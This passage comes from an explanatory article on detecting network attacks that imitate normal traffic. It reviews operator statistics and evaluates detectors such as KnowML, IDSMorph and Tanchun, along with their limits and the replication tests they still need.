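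An added measurement hinders an attacker most when it records something that the attack needs and that benign traffic rarely shows. Taking more measurements does not necessarily make normal traffic harder to imitate. For example, twenty statistics about packet size add little if the attack works with packets of any size.

### What operators reported in 2025 and 2026

Attackers often copy some properties of ordinary visits, but operators' figures do not show how many attacks closely resemble those visits. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large share of the web, blocked 2.4 million attacks made through web requests in the third quarter of 2025. Yoachimik and Pacheco report that nearly 70% came from botnets Cloudflare already knew about. About 20% came from fake browsers or headless browsers, which a program runs without a visible window, or had other suspicious attributes.

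That 20% is the nearest thing to an estimate of how common imitation is. It could be too high, because it includes requests that were suspicious for other reasons, or too low, because it leaves out known botnets, which may also send requests that look like a browser's.

Many attacks still have abnormal request rates. In Qrator Labs' *Q3 2025 DDoS, bad bots, and BGP incidents statistics and overview* (2025), 37.9% of web-request attacks stood out mainly because their request rates differed from those of legitimate users. Another 16% rotated secondary attributes of the client, and 17.2% matched several criteria at once.

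Akamai's *Apps, APIs, and DDoS 2026* (2026) describes a shift towards automated clients that log in and imitate legitimate users. In 2025, unauthorised workflows and abnormal activity made up about 61% of the attacks Akamai recorded on APIs (the interfaces through which programs request data), up from 30% in 2024. But the category is broad, and Akamai could only label activity "abnormal" if it could tell that activity from normal use.

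An attack in April 2026 matched normal traffic in one respect but not in others. DataDome (2026), which sells protection against bots, reports that a content platform received 2.45 billion malicious requests in five hours from 1.2 million addresses. Each address averaged one request every nine seconds, too slow to trigger an ordinary rate limit. Because the attacker rotated addresses, some may have sent requests much faster while they were active.

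The total traffic was conspicuous, averaging about 136,000 requests a second. DataDome identified the sources partly through contradictions, such as clients that presented themselves as a standard browser but opened encrypted connections differently from that browser. This fits the argument of Houmansadr and colleagues, although DataDome is inconsistent about how stealthy the attack was, describing the rate per address both as well below any reasonable limit and as "loud".

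In January 2026, automated buyers sent 16 million requests to a sports organisation's ticket checkout from 3.9 million addresses over six days, according to DataDome. That averages about four requests per address and 31 a second in total, but the harm did not depend on overloading the site.

Most attacks on the network itself are small by the standards of large operators, but they can still look abnormal. In the third quarter of 2026, 98% of those that Cloudflare blocked stayed under 1 gigabit per second. Cloudflare's report on the first half of the year notes that 100 megabits per second is enough to overwhelm a server or website (Cloudflare, 2026). That much traffic would also stand out on most small networks.

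All these figures leave out attacks that the operators missed, and some leave out quiet attacks by design. In its statistics for the second quarter of 2026, Qrator Labs (2026) counts a web-request attack only if it involves at least 100 blocked addresses and 1,000 requests a second. The ticket buyers averaged about a thirtieth of that request rate.

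## Can knowledge of attack tools supply the missing measurements?

An added measurement helps most when it records something an attack requires, but engineers first have to identify it. KnowML, the method Guo and colleagues built alongside their tests, looks for it in the attackers' own software. Many attack tools are public, and their documentation lists the options a user can change. Each option is a way attacks can differ, so it suggests something a detector could measure.

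### Collecting the options

Guo and colleagues collected 7,853 repositories from GitHub, a site where programmers publish code: 2,333 on denial of service through TCP, 2,935 on denial of service through web requests, and 2,585 on password guessing. They used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to extract the tools' options and a description of each from the documentation and code. They recorded which options exist but not the values people give them, because a detector built around particular values could miss an attack that uses others.

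Language models sometimes invent information, so the instructions included examples of repositories with no options and of unrelated repositories that the search had picked up by mistake. After each pass, the software asked the model whether it had missed anything and ran another pass if the answer was yes.

The *KNOWML* manuscript (Guo et al.) compares the results with human labels for 150 repositories. It reports that the model found about 91% of the options people had labelled, while about 53% of the items it listed matched a label. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older general model, found 55% of the labelled options, and a model specialised for this kind of extraction found 6%.

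The low precision matters less than it seems. In the June 2025 version, the researchers attribute most of the mismatches to exact matching, which counts two wordings of the same option as different. In the manuscript, they attribute them to loosely related items such as configuration files. In either case, the software reduced the 184 surplus items to four groups by merging similar ones, and a person can check those quickly.

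A missed option is harder to correct because nobody knows to look for it. If an option appears in three repositories and the model has an independent 9% chance of missing it in each, the model misses it in all three only 0.07% of the time. If the option appears in only one repository, the model misses it 9% of the time, so unusual techniques are the most likely to be missed.

The automated work took about 26 hours, and the TCP repositories cost about $13 to process. Experts then spent about a week checking the output. At ten minutes per repository, one person would have needed about 164 eight-hour days to read everything.

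### Merging and linking them

Different programmers describe the same option differently. KnowML converts each name and description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and groups options whose embeddings are close. It joins two groups only if their least similar members are close enough, which leaves some duplicates but reduces the risk of merging two distinct techniques. The option with the smallest total distance to the others in its group represents that group.

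The result is a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are options, groups of options, repositories and attack families. Guo and colleagues report 5,410 nodes and 27,876 links. They derive three kinds of measurement from it:

- Single options: each distinct option suggests a measurement of its own. An option that controls packet size, for example, suggests measuring packet size.
- Destination totals: some options, such as delays between packets, appear in more than one attack family. KnowML adds up the corresponding measurements over all traffic to the same destination.
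- Option pairs: some options occur together in one tool. Many TCP tools can send acknowledgements and can also split packets into fragments, so KnowML counts fragmented acknowledgements.

The rule also pairs options that are connected only through other options. If one tool combines options A and B, and another combines B and C, the rule pairs A with C. These chains can be any length, so 100 options that all connect in this way would produce all 4,950 possible pairs. The rule therefore excludes very little. The researchers kept the pairs that made sense to them, and they acknowledge that other experts might choose differently.

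A person also decides how to turn each option into a number. KnowML therefore still depends on people to judge what to measure, as Kitsune does, but with KnowML they choose from a much longer list.

The final set has 214 measurements. In the manuscript's list, 58 describe TCP, 42 describe web requests and replies, and 20 describe SSH. The other 94 cover volume, timing, errors, connection state, and ICMP, a protocol for network diagnostics.

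### Following one option

The TCP window is an example of how an option becomes a measurement. A receiver that has run out of room announces a window of zero, and the sender pauses until space is available. This is a normal part of TCP, but an attacker can abuse it to keep many connections open and idle. *TCP Sender Clarification for Persist Condition* (Bashyam, Jethanandani and Ramaiah, 2011) clarified what a server may do about paused connections. A draft of the document from the IETF, which publishes the Internet's technical standards, warns that attackers can tie up a server's resources this way and allows the server to close such connections.

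Once window size is on the list, KnowML updates its statistics with every packet that one machine sends to another. If x is the window in the new packet:

- Count: W increases by 1
- Sum: CS increases by x
- Mean: μ = CS / W
- Squared residuals: SSR increases by (x − μ)²
- Standard deviation: σ = √(SSR / W)

In the worked example of Kitsune, the benign client and the second attacker send packets with the same sizes and timing. If the client announces windows of about 60,000 bytes while the attacker's stay at zero, all of Kitsune's measurements are still identical for the two, but the mean window size would distinguish them.

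A single zero window is weak evidence, because a busy phone can also run out of buffer space. If one benign conversation in 100 contains a zero window, an alarm for each would give a false positive rate of 1%, ten times the practical limit. The mean window is more useful because a few zeros barely lower it. A phone that sends a zero window in two packets out of 100 still has a mean of about 58,800.

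The published formulas compare each new value with a mean that already includes it, so they understate the variation in short flows. For the gaps of 70, 130, 70 and 130 ms in the earlier example, they give a jitter of 23.5 ms instead of 30 ms. The error shrinks as the flow gets longer and affects benign and attack traffic alike, so it probably changes detection very little.

The other, more serious flaw is that old values never fade, unlike in Kitsune. The sums for a server that runs for months would grow far beyond anything in training, and a new attack would barely change its means. A working system would need to make old values fade or reset the totals regularly.

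### Adding up traffic by destination

Suppose a server normally receives 50 new connections a second, two from each of 25 clients. Then 500 attacking machines also open two a second each.

| What the detector counts | Normal | During the attack |
|---|---|---|
| New connections per second from one source | 2 | 2 |
| New connections per second to the server | 50 | 1,050 |

A detector that judges each source separately cannot use this count to tell attackers from clients, but the server's total is 21 times its usual value. If benign connections arrive independently of one another, the benign total exceeds 73 in about 0.1% of seconds. Twelve attacking machines, adding 24 connections a second, would push the total above 73 about half the time.

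Real demand varies much more than this. If a weekly sale brings 400 connections a second, the operator has to set the threshold above 400 to avoid false alarms, and 175 attacking machines could then go undetected at ordinary times. The total would also be the same for 500 attackers as for 500 genuine new visitors connecting at the same rate.

### Scores on the attacks that other detectors missed

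The table gives KnowML's F1 scores from the manuscript, with false positives limited to 0.1%. Most detectors using the other three feature spaces scored at or near zero on these attacks.

| Attack | Gaussian mixture | Single autoencoder | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiberfox AVB | 85.23% | 76.49% | 86.38% |
| Fiberfox BYPASS | 91.85% | 85.76% | 84.31% |
| Slowhttptest | 92.14% | 96.52% | 96.47% |
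| Slowloris, one source | 98.03% | 97.14% | 98.18% |
| Slowloris, distributed | 81.14% | 75.48% | 75.60% |
| Low-rate TCP (simulated) | 76.99% | 91.94% | 92.77% |
| Nkiller2 (simulated) | 88.41% | 91.90% | 92.76% |
| SSH guessing, one connection | 99.94% | 99.94% | 99.94% |
| Password guessing, CICIoT2023 | 97.27% | 97.50% | 97.50% |
| Password guessing, CIC-IDS2017 | 96.07% | 44.76% | 22.43% |

The scores on Slowhttptest and single-source Slowloris are the most convincing because both are live attacks from the same dataset as the benign traffic. All three models detected them well with KnowML's measurements. KnowML wrongly flagged at most 0.0137% of benign test traffic, but at 10,000 packets a second, that would still be about 118,000 false alarms a day if the operator did not merge them.

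Password guessing in CIC-IDS2017 shows that the choice of model still matters when the measurements are better. The single autoencoder raised no false alarms on that network's benign test traffic, so its F1 score of 44.76% implies that it caught only about 29% of the attack. The mixture caught at least 92% with the same measurements, so the measurements contained strong evidence of the attack that the two neural models mostly failed to use.

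The near-perfect scores on the separately recorded SSH attack warrant more caution because, as in the Fiberfox tests, unfamiliar machines may have made the attack easier to detect. That cannot explain all of KnowML's success, because it also did well on password guessing in CICIoT2023, where the benign and attack traffic came from the same network.

KnowML did not always do best. With the Gaussian mixture, it scored about 11 points below the NetFlow-based set on AVB and about 10 points below CICFlowMeter's measurements on low-rate TCP.

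### Which measurements do the work

Guo and colleagues also trained the single autoencoder on parts of the feature space. The table gives average F1 scores for three groups of attacks.

| Measurements | Out-of-dimension | Non-throughput | Mainly distributed floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single options | 93.7% | 77.1% | 66.8% |
| Destination totals | 78.0% | 42.4% | 91.6% |
| Option pairs | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |
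| Single options and totals | 97.2% | 85.3% | 93.4% |
| Single options and pairs | 93.8% | 68.4% | 68.1% |
| Totals and pairs | 78.3% | 45.4% | 96.4% |
| All three | 97.6% | 92.2% | 98.2% |

Single options help most in detecting attacks that do not raise throughput, and destination totals help most in detecting distributed floods. Both results fit the earlier explanations of why those attacks escape detection. Because the two additions solve different problems, adding header fields to a detector that judges each source separately would leave many floods undetected.

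The case for option pairs is much weaker. Used alone, they scored 94.38% on the flood of fragmented acknowledgements, the attack that inspired the count described above. Their average of 10.5% is what a detector would get if it scored 94.38% on that flood and zero on the other eight attacks in the group. The NetFlow-based set scored about 98% on the same flood without option pairs.

Pairs seem to help more in combination. Adding them to the other two kinds raised the average score on non-throughput attacks from 85.3% to 92.2%, but adding them to single options alone lowered it from 77.1% to 68.4%. Although extra measurements cannot remove evidence, they can make an anomaly detector worse by adding variation unrelated to attacks. Chance differences in training may also have contributed. The paper reports one score per combination, without repeated runs, and in its main results the full set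 averages 90.1% on the non-throughput attacks, not 92.2%.

### Speed

Extra measurements take time to extract and score. KnowML's prototype, written in Python, extracted measurements from 600,000 packets in 85.59 seconds on a single processor thread, or about 7,000 packets a second. The public Python version of Kitsune needed 712 seconds. KnowML is slower at scoring: a single autoencoder scored about 25,000 packets a second with KnowML's measurements, compared with 61,000 with Kitsune's smaller set.

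If one thread did both jobs in turn, KnowML would process about 5,500 packets a second, little more than half the 10,000 in the earlier false-alarm examples. During a flood of 25,000 packets a second, it would take more than four and a half minutes to process one minute of traffic, so alarms about any other attack in that traffic would arrive late.

They expect a version in C++, a faster programming language, to do better, citing typical speedups of 8 to 29 times. This would raise extraction to between 56,000 and 203,000 packets a second, enough for a modest network but not for some real networks, where they report a million or more. Nobody has published a test of such a version.

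### Fields that encryption hides

The manuscript excludes attacks that a detector can find only by inspecting payloads, because encryption makes inspection impractical. But many of KnowML's measurements depend on payloads. HTTPS encrypts web request methods, response codes and headers. SSH encrypts logins too, so a network detector would have to infer failed attempts from packet sizes or get that information from the server.

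An operator can avoid the problem by running the detector on the server, or on a proxy that decrypts traffic before passing it on. A detector elsewhere on the network would lose these measurements. It could still read TCP headers, including the window. But QUIC, a newer protocol that can replace TCP, encrypts most of the control signals that TCP leaves visible, according to IETF guidance.

The published scores do not show how much KnowML depends on fields that encryption would hide. Its results on the slow web attacks could come mainly from header contents, which would be hidden, or from connection counts and idle times, which could still be measured.

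### What public tools leave out

KnowML can learn only from code that attackers or researchers have published. A private tool may use techniques that no public repository documents, and KnowML's developers acknowledge that it cannot anticipate entirely new vulnerabilities. They say a new technique can be added to the graph quickly, but someone would also have to write code for the new measurement and retrain the detector.

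They also chose the three attack families in advance. This choice is still an assumption about what attacks look like, though a broader one than Kitsune's. For example, the feature list has no DNS category, so it offers no direct way to find the DNS beacons that every model in Roy and Minu's study missed once addresses and ports were removed.

Another problem with learning from an attack tool's options is that attackers can change them. An attacker who knows that a detector measures delays and packet counts can choose ordinary values for both, unless the attack needs unusual ones to work.

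Guo and colleagues expect KnowML to make evasion harder because an attacker has to satisfy more conditions while keeping the attack effective. That is plausible, but they have not tested KnowML against an attacker who knows the 214 measurements.

### What an independent replication should test

The most important test would use attack tools that played no part in building the measurements. Fiberfox and the program behind the separate SSH recordings are both public on GitHub, so the search may well have collected the same tools that later produced the test attacks. A replication could build the measurements only from repositories published before a cutoff date and test them on tools released later. A harder test would leave out a whole family of tools, for example by building the measurements from TCP and password-guessing tools and testing them on web attacks.

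Another test would separate the value of the graph from the value of measuring more protocols. The three rival feature spaces contain no web or login measurements, so an engineer who added some might do as well as KnowML. One team could spend a week designing measurements from the graph, while another spent a week designing them from the protocols' documentation alone. If both sets performed equally well, there would be little reason to read thousands of repositories. Having several teams work from the same graph would also show how much the results depend on who does the mapping.

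The replication should then remove every field that encryption hides and repeat the tests, choosing thresholds from benign traffic alone and training each model several times. It should include ordinary traffic between the machines that produced the attacks, to check whether the detector reacts to those machines rather than to the attacks. Finally, an attacker who knows all the measurements should try to evade them with attacks that still work against a live server. The researchers should record how much harm goes undetected as well as how many packets the detector flags.

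## Does watching relations between clients and services help?

KnowML's destination totals can reveal attacks that can't be detected from any single flow. Other detectors model relations in more detail by tracking the order of packets within a flow, which clients contact which services, and how a client's visits spread out over time. To evade these detectors, an attacker has to imitate an ordinary client's behaviour as well as its flows.

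### Rhythms and connection graphs

Fu, Li and colleagues (2021) introduced Whisper in *Realtime Robust Malicious Traffic Detection via Frequency Domain Analysis*. Whisper combines each packet's size, protocol and arrival gap into a single number. It then uses a Fourier transform to compute how strongly these numbers fluctuate at each frequency across a flow, and flags flows whose results are far from those of benign traffic.

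Frequencies preserve some information about order that averages discard. In an earlier example, a benign client's 20 gaps alternate between 70 and 130 ms, and an attack uses the same gaps in random order, so both have the same mean and jitter. The transform puts all of the benign client's fluctuation at the fastest frequency, with a squared strength of 360,000. The attack has the same total squared strength, but spread over 19 frequencies, averaging about 19,000 at each.

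In tests with 14 attacks, Whisper's AUC ranged from 0.932 to 0.999. When attackers added up to eight benign packets for each malicious one, its AUC fell by at most 10.46%, compared with 35.4% for Kitsune. But at the thresholds in the published results, Whisper's false positive rate exceeded the practical limit of 0.1% for 13 of the 14 attacks and reached 23% for one.

Guo and colleagues could not reproduce Whisper's published results, even after contacting its developers. They added in June 2025 that leaving Whisper out of their comparison was not a judgement of the original work.

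*Detecting Unknown Encrypted Malicious Traffic in Real Time* (Fu, Li and Xu, 2023) presents HyperVision, a detector that analyzes a graph of connections instead of single flows. Each address is a node, and the traffic between addresses forms the edges. HyperVision merges large groups of similar short flows into one edge, so hundreds of brief password-guessing sessions become a single, conspicuous edge. For longer flows, it stores the distribution of packet sizes and of the gaps between packets. It then looks for edges that differ from the others at the same node.

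On 80 new recordings of attacks, HyperVision had an average F1 score of 96.0%. On 44 of them, none of the five detectors it was compared with reached 80%. Mixing benign traffic into the attacks lowered HyperVision's F1 score by at most 4.3%, because the extra packets changed individual flows but not the pattern of contacts.

### How IDSMorph encodes a visit

*IDSMorph* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) combines both ideas. It starts from the observation that visits to the same service resemble one another. (Hao Fu, who led this work, is not the Fu behind Whisper and HyperVision.) Fu and colleagues measured ten Google searches and found a correlation of only about 0.6 between the payloads, but about 0.99 between the packet sizes. Each search loads the same kinds of page elements in a similar order. Ten searches is a very small sample, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not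 establish long-term stability.

IDSMorph represents a flow as a sequence of packets, each with three values:

- xᵢ = (size, gap since the previous packet, direction)

A neural network finds local patterns, such as a small request followed by several large replies, and combines them into an embedding of the whole flow. The network is trained on unlabelled Internet traffic. IDSMorph makes altered copies of each flow by hiding, reordering, deleting or duplicating some packets, and the network learns to give these copies nearly the same embedding as the original while keeping different flows apart. It must also reconstruct the original sequence from the embedding. A lost or repeated packet should therefore not make a benign flow look like an attack.

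IDSMorph's input contains no header fields such as the TCP window. If an attack like Nkiller2 had the same packet sizes, gaps and directions as a benign flow, the two flows would have identical embeddings. IDSMorph could then detect the attack only through the attack's pattern of visits.

To model these patterns, IDSMorph builds a graph of clients and services. It defines a service by grouping similar flows instead of relying on addresses and ports, since one server can offer several services at the same port. A second network then updates each client's representation using the services it contacts, and each service's using its clients. For a flow between client u and service v, the result is:

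- interaction embedding = W(hᵤ, hᵥ, e)

Here hᵤ and hᵥ represent the client and the service, e is the flow embedding, and W is a learned combination of the three. Suppose an infected laptop requests a file from a server exactly as its owner's colleagues do, but also contacts 40 other servers that they never use. Those extra contacts make hᵤ unusual even though the flow for the file request looks ordinary.

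### Boundaries built after deployment

The two networks stay fixed after training. What changes from one network to another is the definition of normal, which IDSMorph derives from live, unlabelled traffic. In each time window it clusters the embeddings and takes the average of the largest cluster as the centre of normal behaviour. It does this in four ways:

- local service: flows to one service;
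- global service: flows to similar services on different servers;
- local client: each client's sequence of visits to one service;
- global client: each client's sequence of visits across all services.

IDSMorph flags a flow if it is too far from even one of these centres. An attacker therefore has to stay close to all of them, but false alarms also add up. If each of four boundaries wrongly flags 0.1% of benign flows, together they can flag up to 0.4%.

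To keep a brief disturbance from moving a boundary, IDSMorph stores the centres from recent windows and tests whether they fluctuate around a stable level. If they do not, it treats the change as lasting and adopts the newest centre. If they do, it estimates the centre from earlier ones with a standard time-series model:

- Bₜ = φ₁Bₜ₋₁ + θ₁εₜ₋₁ + θ₂εₜ₋₂ + εₜ

B is the value of the centre, ε is the error in each window, and the other symbols are fitted weights. A history of eight windows worked best in their tests.

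All this depends on benign traffic forming the largest cluster. Fu and colleagues assume that the attacker controls fewer than half of the devices, but most of the flows could still be malicious. Suppose 20 clients each open 10 connections to a server, and an attacker opens 1,000 from one machine. The attacker has one device in 21 but five-sixths of the flows, so the local service centre could end up in the attack traffic. The local client boundary would still work, because it counts each client once. With 500 attacking machines and 25 clients, as in the earlier example of a distributed attack, the client boundary could fail too.

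Services with few visitors are another difficulty. Until IDSMorph has enough traffic to build a boundary, it leaves their flows unclassified.

### What the IDSMorph tests found

Fu and colleagues compared IDSMorph with 16 rivals on 14 public datasets. Losses in the table are in F1 points, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test | IDSMorph | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Average AUC on 14 datasets | 0.9994 | 0.9356 for the best |
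| Loss in a different network | at most 0.12 | 55.43 on average |
| Loss when traffic imitates normal packets | under 2 | more than 66 in similar tests |
| Loss when traffic also imitates user interactions | under 3 | not reported |

The 0.12 figure comes from the summary, while the detailed results put the loss in a different network at no more than 1 point. Older detectors did worse here than in their developers' own tests. HyperVision averaged an AUC of 0.897, compared with 0.988 originally. Whisper averaged 0.843 and fell to 0.548, close to chance, on CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

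The comparison between networks gives IDSMorph an advantage, because it rebuilt its boundaries from the new network's traffic while the competing detectors kept what they had learned elsewhere. The competing detectors still lost more than 34 points when Fu and colleagues retrained them on 5% of the new data. The published tests do not include a simpler remedy, which is to reset each competing detector's threshold on recent benign traffic, as an operator would.

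Modelling relations between clients and services helped IDSMorph, but judging each flow against its own service helped more. Removing the interaction embeddings, which model these relations, lowered its F1 score by 13.31 points. The score fell by 21.42 points without boundaries that adapt to live traffic, and by 29.85 points when all services shared one boundary.

The F1 score also depends on how similar two flows must be to count as the same service. It was 91.0% at a threshold of 0.8, 99.9% at 0.9 and 96.0% at 0.95. An operator without labelled attacks would have little way of finding the best threshold.

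In the imitation tests, the simulated attackers had full knowledge of benign packet patterns, and in the harder test they also copied recorded user interactions. Their multi-step behaviour still differed from that of real users. Fu and colleagues do not claim that IDSMorph can resist every such attack, and they concede that imitating all observed service accesses "can remove detection evidence". If that happened, the total variation distance would be close to 0 for these measurements too.

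### A month on a working network

Fu and colleagues also ran IDSMorph for a month at a research organisation, where a red team (testers who play the attackers) chose its own methods and times. IDSMorph detected everything the team did, including slow contact with control servers and encrypted data theft. Its precision was 99.99%.

That precision is extraordinary for a network with so little malicious traffic. Of its 2.268 billion traffic records, less than 0.0005%, or at most about 11,000, were malicious. If Fu and colleagues calculated precision over all the records, IDSMorph raised one or two false alarms in a month. A false positive rate of 0.1% would have meant more than two million false alarms.

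The red team attacked only test systems in a controlled part of the network. If staff seldom used those systems, IDSMorph may have flagged any unfamiliar contact with them. Testing it on ordinary visits to those systems would show whether it can distinguish an attack from a harmless first visit. Fu and colleagues also point out that the attack records do not prove that all other traffic was benign.

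With backbone traffic added to make the background more varied, IDSMorph's F1 score stayed above 99%, while the other detectors' scores fell below 5%. With attacks this rare, a detector could catch every attack, wrongly flag only 0.1% of benign traffic and still score about 1%. The low scores show that the other detectors raised too many false alarms, but not that they missed the attacks.

### Tanchun and the timing of web visits

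*Tanchun* (Li, Tan and colleagues, October 2026) has the narrower purpose of detecting denial of service through web requests. It uses only basic flow records, so it works on encrypted traffic. Unlike IDSMorph, it is a supervised detector, so it needs labelled attacks.

Tanchun collects all flows between one client and one server and divides them into 15 one-second slots. For each slot it records how many flows began, along with statistics on their packets and bytes. Li and colleagues also define seven attributes of a client's behaviour: how intensively it visits, how much of the time it is active, how long it stays active without a break, how regular its timing is, how steady its rate is, and how uniform its flows are in packets and in bytes. The last four use a score based on the mean μ and standard deviation σ:

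- S = 1 / (1 + σ/μ)

S is 1 when values never vary and falls towards 0 as they vary more. Suppose a bot opens one connection every second, while a person opens 6 in the 1st second, 1 in the 2nd, 4 in the 8th, 1 in the 9th, 3 in the 10th and none in the others.

| Over 15 seconds | Bot | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Total connections | 15 | 15 |
| Connections per active second | 1 | 3 |
| Share of seconds active | 1 | 0.33 |
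| Longest unbroken run, as a share of 15 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Regularity of timing (S) | 1 | 0.51 |
| Steadiness of rate (S) | 1 | 0.61 |

A detector that only counts connections over the whole period cannot distinguish two patterns with the same total, but one that records when the connections occur can. Tanchun rates each attribute as low, medium or high. It uses these ratings only in training, to teach a neural network which differences between sequences matter. After training, the network receives only the sequence of slots.

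### Lower rates, pauses and unseen tools

Li and colleagues trained Tanchun on a flood from a tool called LOIC, then removed some of each bot's flows from the test data. Tanchun had the highest F1 score at every reduced rate. With three-quarters of the flows removed, it scored 32.7% higher than the same network trained without the attributes. The scores of HyperVision and NetVigil, another graph-based detector, fell more because both rely heavily on volume, such as the number of flows between two addresses, which doesn't distinguish a bot from a person once the bot sends as few flows.

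Another test added one-second pauses to the attack. Pauses make a bot less persistent and less regular, but its flows remain uniform in size. Tanchun again did best, and when pauses took up 40% of the attack, the network without attributes scored 13.6% lower.

The next table gives F1 scores for two other changes. In the first, the benign traffic comes from a week later than the training data. In the second, the detector is trained on one attack tool and tested on others.

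| Detector | Later benign traffic | Unseen tools |
|---|---|---|
| Tanchun | 98.2% | 95.5% |
| Tanchun without attributes | 90.2% | 87.1% |
| Tanchun without time slots | 98.0% | 29.2% |
| NetVigil | 27.1% | 81.3% |
| HyperVision | 27.2% | 76.3% |
| NetBeacon (judges single flows) | 93.2% | 7.5% |

The fall to 29.2% without time slots is the clearest evidence for Tanchun's design. Different tools produce different volumes of traffic, but they share a mechanically regular timing that is lost when a detector adds up traffic over the whole period.

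Slowloris was the hardest tool for several rival detectors to catch. Its individual flows closely resemble those of benign visitors, so detectors that look for unusual flows have little to flag. NetVigil, which groups flows by client and server but does not model how they develop over time, also did worse on Slowloris than on the other tools.

HyperVision scored low partly because Li and colleagues gave every detector the same basic flow records, whereas HyperVision is designed to use the size and timing of individual packets. They attribute its 27.2% to ordinary changes in benign traffic that anomaly detectors mistake for attacks.

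Some of the other tests may have been too easy. In one, each bot sent only two requests a second, and Tanchun scored 99.9%. But NetBeacon, which classifies flows one at a time, scored 99.7% on the same test, where each flow was meant to be inconspicuous. The attack traffic came from a different network than the benign traffic, which may have made it easy to detect. The test with unseen tools is more convincing, because all its traffic came from one network.

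Li and colleagues report no false positive rates, but Tanchun misclassified 0.4% of flows on the later benign traffic. If half of these errors were false alarms, its false positive rate would be above 0.2%, twice the practical limit.

### Does each added view only move the problem?

An attacker who knows that a detector examines relations can imitate those too. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (Galli, Venturi and colleagues, 2026) explains that graph-based detectors withstand changes to packet counts and durations fairly well because they also use the pattern of connections. But an attacker who controls a machine inside the network can change that pattern by making harmless connections to other machines. In earlier studies cited in the paper, small changes of this kind sometimes let nearly all of an attack through.

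Galli and colleagues retrained a detector on benign flows that they had reassigned to machines with few connections. This improved detection of altered attacks by up to 90 percentage points. They warn that such training generally works only against attacks that resemble the training examples.

Watching relations between clients and services means attackers must also imitate normal relations, which can be harder. They can easily add harmless connections, but they cannot leave out the ones the attack needs. For example, malware that searches for new victims has to contact many machines, however much ordinary traffic surrounds it. But a thief who uses a stolen account to copy files from a server the account's owner uses every day needs no unusual connections, so a graph of contacts does little to hinder the theft.

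The same is true of timing: as with a rate limit, imitating human pauses hinders a flood much more than it hinders password guessing.

### Measuring the harm at the server

A defender can also measure the harm an attack does. The survey *Detecting and Mitigating DDoS Attacks with AI* (2025) explains that denial of service through web requests mainly burdens the server's software and computing resources, and that the number of packets is often not the problem. The traffic of a slow attack like Slowloris may look normal in every respect, but the attack must fill the server's pool of connections to succeed.

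Tanchun's statistics do not include how long connections last, and it counts a connection only in the second it begins. A client that opened 50 connections and then kept them open without sending data would count as active for one second out of 15.

A program on the server can count open connections. *Mitigating Low-volume DoS Attacks with Data-driven Resource Accounting* (2022) describes ROKI, which tracks the resources each client uses. In a test with Slowloris, ROKI counted each client's new connections, identified the attacker and began closing the attacker's connections at the 10th second. A benign client could connect again from the 14th second.

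Counting connections per client fails if 1,000 machines hold one each. The total still shows that the server is full but, as with total traffic, not which clients to block. A time limit on requests helps. *SDN-Assisted Network-Based Mitigation of Slow DDoS Attacks* (2018) points out that, without such a limit, a slow request can tie up a server's resources indefinitely. In the earlier example of a 1,000-connection server, closing unfinished requests after 10 seconds would force the attacker to open 100 connections a second, instead of ten, to keep the server full. The slow attack then needs a high connection rate, which ordinary detectors can measure.

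For password guessing, the equivalent measurement is the number of failed logins. *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing* (Javed and Paxson, 2013) studies attacks in which each source makes only a few guesses and looks like a user who has mistyped a password. Javed and Paxson model how often legitimate users fail to log in and look for significant changes in the site-wide total of failed logins. After detecting an attack, they work out which of the sources active at that time appear to have acted together.

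Suppose a site averages 300 failed logins a day, with a standard deviation of 40. If the daily counts follow a bell curve, a limit of 424 gives a false alarm on about one day in 1,000. An attacker who stays below that limit can make about 124 wrong guesses on an average day, whether from one machine or 10,000. In the earlier web example, the one-minute limit on requests allowed 1.8 million guesses a day. Real failed-login totals vary more than in this example, for instance after a forced password change, so the login limit would have to be higher.

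An attacker can still stay under such a limit, but doing so restricts the attack itself, whereas matching a normal packet size or rhythm may not. The measurements have to come from the server or its logs, and an intruder who has taken over the server could falsify them. They also come late, because the count doesn't change until connections fill up or logins fail. Some attacks leave no such trace. A thief who already has the right password produces no failed logins, and malware that quietly contacts its operator may not burden any server enough to be noticed.
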